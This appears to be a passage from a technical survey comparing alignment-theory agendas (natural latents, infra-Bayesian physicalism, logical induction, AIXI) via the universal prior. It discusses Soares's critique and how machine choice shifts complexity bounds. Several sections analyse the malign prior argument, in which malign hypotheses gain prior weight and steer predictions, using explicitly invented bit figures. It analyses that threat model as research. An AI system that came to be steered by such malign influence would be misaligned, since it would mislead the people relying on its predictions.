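Good models of the individual strings do not guarantee a natural latent either. The 2015 paper *Algorithmic statistics, prediction and machine learning* notes that the random line, the point on it and the pair are all stochastic, even though no string represents what the line and the point have in common.

### Soares's criticism and the replies

The question of when natural latents exist is also central to the best-known criticism of the wider agenda. Soares (2023), in *A rough and incomplete review*, shares the agenda's aim and explains it with a box of gas. Suppose we want to predict the velocity of one particle a long time from now. Without nearly perfect knowledge of the starting conditions, even a superintelligence could do no better than work out the average energy and use the standard distribution for that energy, so it would need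 the concept of energy or something equivalent. Soares wants to know whether concepts such as "tree" and "window" are similarly unavoidable.

Soares found that Wentworth's theorems at the time did not support such claims. One theorem concerns a process that repeatedly resamples one of infinitely many random variables, given the values of all the others. The information that survives this process is the candidate abstraction. Soares constructed an infinite example in which the result was not the limit of the results for finite parts of it. He therefore could not use the theorem to draw conclusions about windows, of which there are only finitely many.

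Soares had a deeper objection to another theorem, which assumes that a small summary of the relevant information exists and derives a convenient mathematical form for the data from that assumption. He thought this was close to assuming the conclusion, because he wanted to know why such summaries exist and how to find them. In the exchange that Soares published, Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap and that he had paid too little attention to it. Wentworth later added that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to finite cases.

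The newer theorems largely resolve the complaint about infinity, because both versions of the natural latent theorem apply to as few as two data points and include explicit error terms. But they do not explain why summaries exist. Wentworth and Lorell state that a given distribution may have no natural latent, exact or approximate, and they rely on examples such as gases and dice to suggest that interesting natural latents are common.

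Soares also expects that any definition loose enough to include windows will allow a great many abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals will determine which ones it uses. Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect more agreement between minds. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the observations, so a system that has to predict one part of the world from another through a narrow channel will tend to represent it. It is also the largest variable that each observation determines by itself, so a system that must cope with losing some inputs will tend to track it. They offer these reasons as intuitions and have not proved that any kind of learning system behaves this way.

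## Whether results carry over from one agenda to another

The universal prior is a reference point for two agendas if we can compare their constructions by combining their theorems about the prior, without new assumptions. Whether we can depends partly on what each agenda assigns a complexity or a prior weight to.

| Line of work | What has a complexity or a weight | What this determines |
|---|---|---|
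| Solomonoff induction and AIXI | Sequences of observations | The probability of the next observation |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Physicalist hypotheses | How much each hypothesis affects the expected loss |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Policies | How rarely a random policy does as well as the agent |
| Logical induction | Logical sentences | A minimum price for any sentence that the theory does not refute |
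| Natural abstractions | Individual strings | Whether a summary holds exactly the shared information |

We can write almost everything in the middle column as a string, so the same function K applies. A sentence is a string of symbols, and a policy for a fixed number of cycles is a finite table of actions. Physicalist hypotheses are the exception, because they are sets of contributions that link programs to physics, and nobody has yet settled how a machine should describe such a hypothesis.

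### Links through the universal prior

Logical induction has the strongest link to the universal prior M. If we treat a bit string as a sentence about new symbols, the inductor's limiting prices P∞ dominate M. We can combine this result with Kosoy and Appel's remark that a selfish physicalist agent behaves like a Cartesian agent with an unusual prior over its observations. The agent's program determines its actions, so the program and this prior together assign a probability to every history.

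Suppose those probabilities are computable and take a million bits to describe, including the agent's source code. M then loses at most about a million bits more than the physicalist agent's own predictions. If P∞ loses at most 50 bits more than M, it follows that

loss(P∞) ≤ loss(M) + 50 ≤ loss(physicalist predictions) + 1,000,050

This comparison passes the test because it relates a construction from one agenda to one from another, and the people who proved the two halves did not need to know about each other's work. But it has little practical value. It concerns limiting prices, and nobody can tell when a market has reached them. It covers prediction but not reward. It also leaves out physicalist agents whose Knightian uncertainty affects their predictions, because a set of distributions has no single log loss.

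P∞ strictly dominates M, so a loss bound for P∞ does not imply one for M. AIXI Labs, an AI safety organisation that builds on algorithmic information theory, lists as an open question whether any limit-computable predictor is superior to Solomonoff induction. P∞ is already superior when judged by total log loss. But its advantage is unlimited only on sequences that no program can print, so someone who expects a computable world may not consider it much of an improvement over Solomonoff induction.

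The link between natural latents and the universal prior is simpler. Suppose the customer in the bar has latent Λ, the bartender has latent Λ′, and K(Λ′|Λ) is 60 bits. A universal machine given Λ and then a series of coin flips will print Λ′ with probability at least 2^(−60). If Λ′ is 100,000 random bits long, a blind guess would succeed with probability 2^(−100,000), so knowing the customer's latent makes the bartender's far easier to guess. However, this doesn't imply that the two make similar predictions about the next drink.

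Hypotheses can be translated only from Cartesian to physicalist form, and only one at a time. A Cartesian hypothesis has a physicalist counterpart with the same expected losses, but the counterpart may have a very different prior weight. A theorem that averages over hypotheses, such as AIXI's optimality theorem, therefore can't carry over until someone defines the physicalist prior. Even then, there would be no physicalist version of AIXI for the theorem to apply to.

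### Links between the agendas' own constructions

Logical induction and physicalism both concern beliefs about what programs output, so it seems possible to combine them without the universal prior. We might use a logical inductor's prices as a physicalist agent's beliefs about programs, but if the prices form a single probability distribution, the bridge transform counts nearly every program as running.

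Suppose nobody has run a program with a ten-bit output, and nothing physical depends on that output. If the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output, the upper probability that the program is not running is 1, as it should be. If a market instead prices each of the 1,024 possible outputs at 1/1,024, this upper probability falls to 1/1,024, because the rewriting test allows us to replace every output with ten zeros, and the result must not exceed the probability that the agent gave to ten zeros. In general, the upper probability equals the price of the least likely output.

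The missing step is a rule that turns prices into suitable sets of distributions. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, allows that logical induction may turn out to be useful in her theory of agents that can run programs on a computer, but she identifies several shortcomings. Its guarantees concern beliefs rather than achieving goals, and they give no useful rates. The inductor receives theorems in a fixed order, whereas an agent should choose which programs to run. The inductor also doesn't use what it has learned to improve how it learns.

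Kosoy sketches a different way to turn beliefs about programs into beliefs about the world. A machine that could look up the output of any program could also draw samples from the universal prior. If we replace the true outputs with an agent's beliefs about them, the same machine turns those beliefs into predictions of observations. "The world is a sample from the universal prior" then becomes a short hypothesis, and an agent that learns more about computations also improves its predictions of the world. This is the most direct proposal for joining the two subjects, but it is still a research direction, with no theorem yet about how good the predictions would be.

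For logical induction and natural latents, the difficulty is that dominance works in only one direction. The number of bits that two strings share is a difference:

I(x₁ : x₂) = K(x₁) + K(x₂) − K(x₁, x₂)

Suppose each string takes 5,000 bits to describe and the pair takes 10,000, so the strings share no information. If we measure description length by P∞ instead, dominance ensures only that no length increases by more than a constant. The pair might take 9,000 bits while each string still takes 5,000, and the strings would then share 1,000 bits. A summary that captures everything the strings share under one measure may not do so under the other, so the theorem about natural latents would need a new proof. The version for random variables does not help, because it assumes that both agents assign the same probabilities to the data, and two logical inductors can have different limits.

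Physicalism and natural abstractions share more terms than results. The theorem about natural latents applies to the policies of several agents because these policies are strings. It shows that two natural latents of the same policies must nearly determine each other. But physicalist intelligence depends on which policies have lower losses, and inequalities between complexities do not determine that.

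Both lines of work also refer to sophistication, which measures only a string's structure. Kosoy wants to use it to repair the theory of how fast agents learn. An agent guessing a random 1,000-bit password faces an environment with about 1,000 bits of complexity but almost no sophistication. No learning method beats trial and error here, so she hopes for bounds that count structured and random information separately. If the same password opens two locks that have nothing else in common, it is a natural latent of the two locks, even though it is noise by the measure of sophistication. The password would thus count as something the agent cannot be expected to learn quickly in a theorem about sophistication, but as a concept the agents share in a theorem about natural latents.

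### A theorem with several uses

The 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane is the best example of a result that carries over unchanged. It concerns sequences in which some bits follow a rule and the rest may be uncomputable. According to Wyeth and Hutter, supervised learning originally motivated the theorem, because the examples may be far harder to predict than their labels. They apply the theorem to an agent's history, with actions in place of examples and percepts in place of labels.

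Kosoy cites the same theorem as a starting point for studying agents whose world matches none of their hypotheses, the problem that led her to infra-Bayesianism. The theorem also came up in the discussion of whether the universal prior can find patterns among mathematical theorems. It applies in each case because the object is the same, a universal prior over bit strings.

Kosoy specifies that the theorem covers a particular version of Solomonoff induction. The positive result needs the normalized prior, so the claim "Solomonoff induction predicts regular subsequences" is true or false depending on whether the prior is normalized, and the term "Solomonoff induction" is used for both versions. AIXI Labs still lists the right way to normalize the prior as an open question.

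The theorem covers only bits that earlier bits fully determine. Kosoy suggests extending it to bits that a rule predicts with some probability. Wyeth and Hutter also leave open whether this can be done. A proof or disproof would be a result for both agendas. Kosoy would also like versions of the theorem for agents that act and for priors with limited memory.

### What an additive constant can change

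Changing the universal machine shifts every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. The theorems about limits in logical induction still hold, because they state only that some constant exists. Results about natural latents still hold if the latents are much longer than the constant. The malign prior argument compares the lengths of two hypotheses, so the shift can change its conclusion. Physicalist intelligence is measured in bits, so the shift can change its value.

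The invented figures below show how one change of machine affects several claims. Machines U and V can each run the other's programs with a 300-bit translation, in line with Kolmogorov's guess of hundreds of bits for reasonable machines. No entry measured in bits changes by more than 300 bits. For the two agents, we change only the prior over policies and keep the prior over physicalist hypotheses fixed.

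| | Machine U | Machine V |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest honest hypothesis | 1,000 bits | 900 bits |
| Shortest malign hypothesis | 850 bits | 1,100 bits |
| Odds before the two disagree | 2^150 to 1 for the malign one | 2^200 to 1 for the honest one |
| Largest possible total loss if the honest hypothesis is always right | 1,000 bits | 900 bits |
| Physicalist intelligence of agent A | 1,000 bits | 1,250 bits |
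| Physicalist intelligence of agent B | 1,200 bits | 950 bits |

The prior predicts well on both machines, losing at most a millionth of a bit per observation over a billion observations. Malign hypotheses have most of the weight on U but not on V. The intelligence ranking of agents A and B also reverses between the machines, although an agent that scores 10,000 bits on U would still rank above both on V. If we also changed the prior over physicalist hypotheses, there would be no limit on how much these scores could change.

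Changing the universal machine can shift the description length of each hypothesis by up to a constant, so the gap between two hypotheses can change by up to twice that constant. Kosoy told Filan that simpler bridge rules might make a malign hypothesis a hundred bits shorter, which multiplies its relative weight by 2^100. The hypothesis is certain to keep some of this advantage on another machine only if the program that translates between the machines is shorter than 50 bits, or about six characters of text, and no realistic translation between programming languages is that short.

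This means that a bit count made on one machine is not evidence about another, unless the gap is large or someone shows that the attackers can adapt to any machine. The argument could still hold on V, because a civilisation that wants to influence V's users may live in a universe that is simple to describe on V, and some other malign hypothesis may then be short.

Even on a single machine, the simplicity of a result can be measured by the length of the shortest program that produces it or by the total weight of all the programs that do. The essay *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* proposes the second measure. Suppose one 4-bit program predicts a 0 and three 5-bit programs predict a 1. The shortest program predicts 0, but the total weights are 2/32 for 0 and 3/32 for 1, so Solomonoff induction gives 1 a probability of 60%.

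For finite strings, the two measures differ by at most a constant. The essay replies that even a constant of 10 bits allows a factor of 1,024 in probability, which can decide a comparison between particular hypotheses. This matters for the malign prior argument, because about a million malign programs of 870 bits each would together have as much weight as one of 850 bits. An estimate that counts only the shortest program of each kind may therefore be too low for either side.

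Kosoy controls the constant when measuring how purposeful an agent's behaviour is. Unlike Legg–Hutter intelligence, which relies on a single machine's prior, her measure considers every computable utility function and every universal machine. A policy scores highly if it is hard to match at maximising one of these utility functions under the corresponding universal prior, after subtracting the bits needed to describe the function and the machine. The measure still depends on a choice of machine, but only for description lengths, so this choice changes the score by at most a constant.

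AIXI has an infinite score on this measure, and a computable policy's score is at most about the policy's own complexity. An agent that does nothing scores low because its policy is very simple. If we fix the prior in advance, the score depends on that choice again, so changing the machine can change the score.

One criticism applies to both a Cartesian measure of intelligence and a physicalist one, because both rate an agent by how hard it is for a simple policy to match the agent's. In the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a commenter objected that a brute-force search can be very effective but would get a low score on the Cartesian measure because its description is short. Kosoy agreed, and called the version without limits on computing power only a toy model. She would replace K with a measure that takes computation into account. Physicalist intelligence has the same weakness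 and the same remedy.

### What researchers use the ideal for

Wyeth gives AIXI the most central role. In the introduction to his series of posts *AIXI Agent foundations*, he argues that its theory should be a central paradigm for the study of agents. He wants researchers to turn the limitations that people informally attribute to AIXI into theorems, and expects that many can be repaired or will not arise in practice. At AIXI Labs, he provisionally holds that AIXI is the minimal model rich enough to contain the problems of aligning a superintelligence, a position he calls a "modest stance".

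Wyeth and Hutter say the original AIXI was meant to be a formal gold standard with almost no parameters. They concentrate on the most direct modification of it, which they think researchers have neglected. To keep to that scope, they leave out several "more extreme departures" from the framework, including infra-Bayesian physicalism and updateless decision theory, but they do not argue that physicalism is incompatible with their approach. As a result, their theorems on joint AIXI, which predicts its own actions along with its percepts, have no physicalist counterpart, although both theories try to describe an agent that is part of its world.

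Kosoy also begins with AIXI, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls the starting point of her research, but she organises that research around what AIXI gets wrong:

- It needs unlimited computing power.
- It does well on average but has no guarantee in any particular environment.
- Its goals can refer only to what it observes.
- Its hypotheses give its own viewpoint a privileged place in the universe.
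- It defines an ideal agent but does not help to recognise or describe real ones.

Other researchers would recognise most of this list. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the obstacles for agents that are part of their environment, and also stresses that such an agent cannot hold a complete model of a world larger than itself. It compares two imaginary agents: Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it, and Emmy, who lives inside her world. AIXI is like Alexei. Demski and Garrabrant write that they set AIXI up "as a bit of a foil", but also as inspiration, because they feel they understand how Alexei works and want to understand Emmy in the same way.

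Garrabrant uses AIXI as a contrast in *Embedded Agency*, while in *Logical Induction* he and his co-authors prove a result comparing their own construction with the universal prior. Wentworth relied on Solomonoff's loss bound when he argued that malign hypotheses should lose their influence in the long run. But his theorem with Lorell about natural latents uses ordinary probability theory, and the version for strings uses Kolmogorov complexity and does not need a universal prior.

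A shared starting point seems to help researchers assess each other's work. Demski and Wentworth both reviewed a draft of Kosoy's overview, and she reviewed the essay about the bar. The University of Sydney included Hutter, Wyeth and Kosoy in the same series of talks. In reply to a comment on its announcement, AIXI Labs said it hoped to develop a common language in which safety researchers and academic learning theorists can investigate claims about risk. This is decent evidence that the vocabulary is useful, but weaker evidence that AIXI is useful as a reference point, since people trained in probability and computability could check each other's proofs without referring to it.

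The theories also resemble each other in form. A commenter on *Embedded World-Models* describes Solomonoff induction and the logical induction algorithm as two instances of the same design, in which an impractically powerful reasoner pools the strategies of weaker ones. The proofs that bound the two methods' losses follow the same pattern, but each theorem still needs its own proof.

The commenter finds the design unpromising because any agent we could build would be one of the weaker strategies, which the theory treats as black boxes, so the theory wouldn't explain what made that agent rational. This is a serious objection to using the ideal to guide design. It matters less for comparisons, since a loss bound can be informative about a strategy without explaining how it works.

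In the discussion of Yudkowsky (2021), *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*, one reader distinguished four stages in understanding a problem: having no idea how to solve it, knowing how to solve it with infinite computing power, knowing how with a finite but absurdly large amount, and knowing how with a realistic amount. The reader thought each step between stages could be as big an advance as the one before, and that Solomonoff induction achieves only the first step. Logical induction gets from infinite to absurdly large computing power, as its inventors more or less concede. A theorem relating its limit to the universal prior is useful for checking that nothing important was lost in that step, but it cannot help with what remains.

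A commenter on the announcement from AIXI Labs raises another objection, arguing that AIXI solves the wrong problem because it maximises reward, whereas the designers of real systems use reward as a signal of the behaviour they want. The commenter would instead study agents that try to help a person whose wishes they do not fully know. If the commenter is right, even a proof that some agent approaches AIXI would not show that the agent does what anyone intended. The objection does not apply to the universal prior's role in prediction, and the commenter expects algorithmic information theory to remain a good toolkit.

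Kosoy's plans may further reduce what the agendas have in common. AIXI's hypotheses are programs for a universal machine, a language she calls very powerful but infeasible to work with, because a program can use any amount of time or never stop. She reports that simply adding limits on time or memory does not work well, and she wants a more "frugal" language in which an agent could find good policies quickly. The invariance theorem requires that each machine can run the other's programs, and a language restricted in this way could not express every program for a universal machine. Description lengths in the new language might then exceed K by any number of bits, and the theorems that connect her work to the universal prior would need new proofs.
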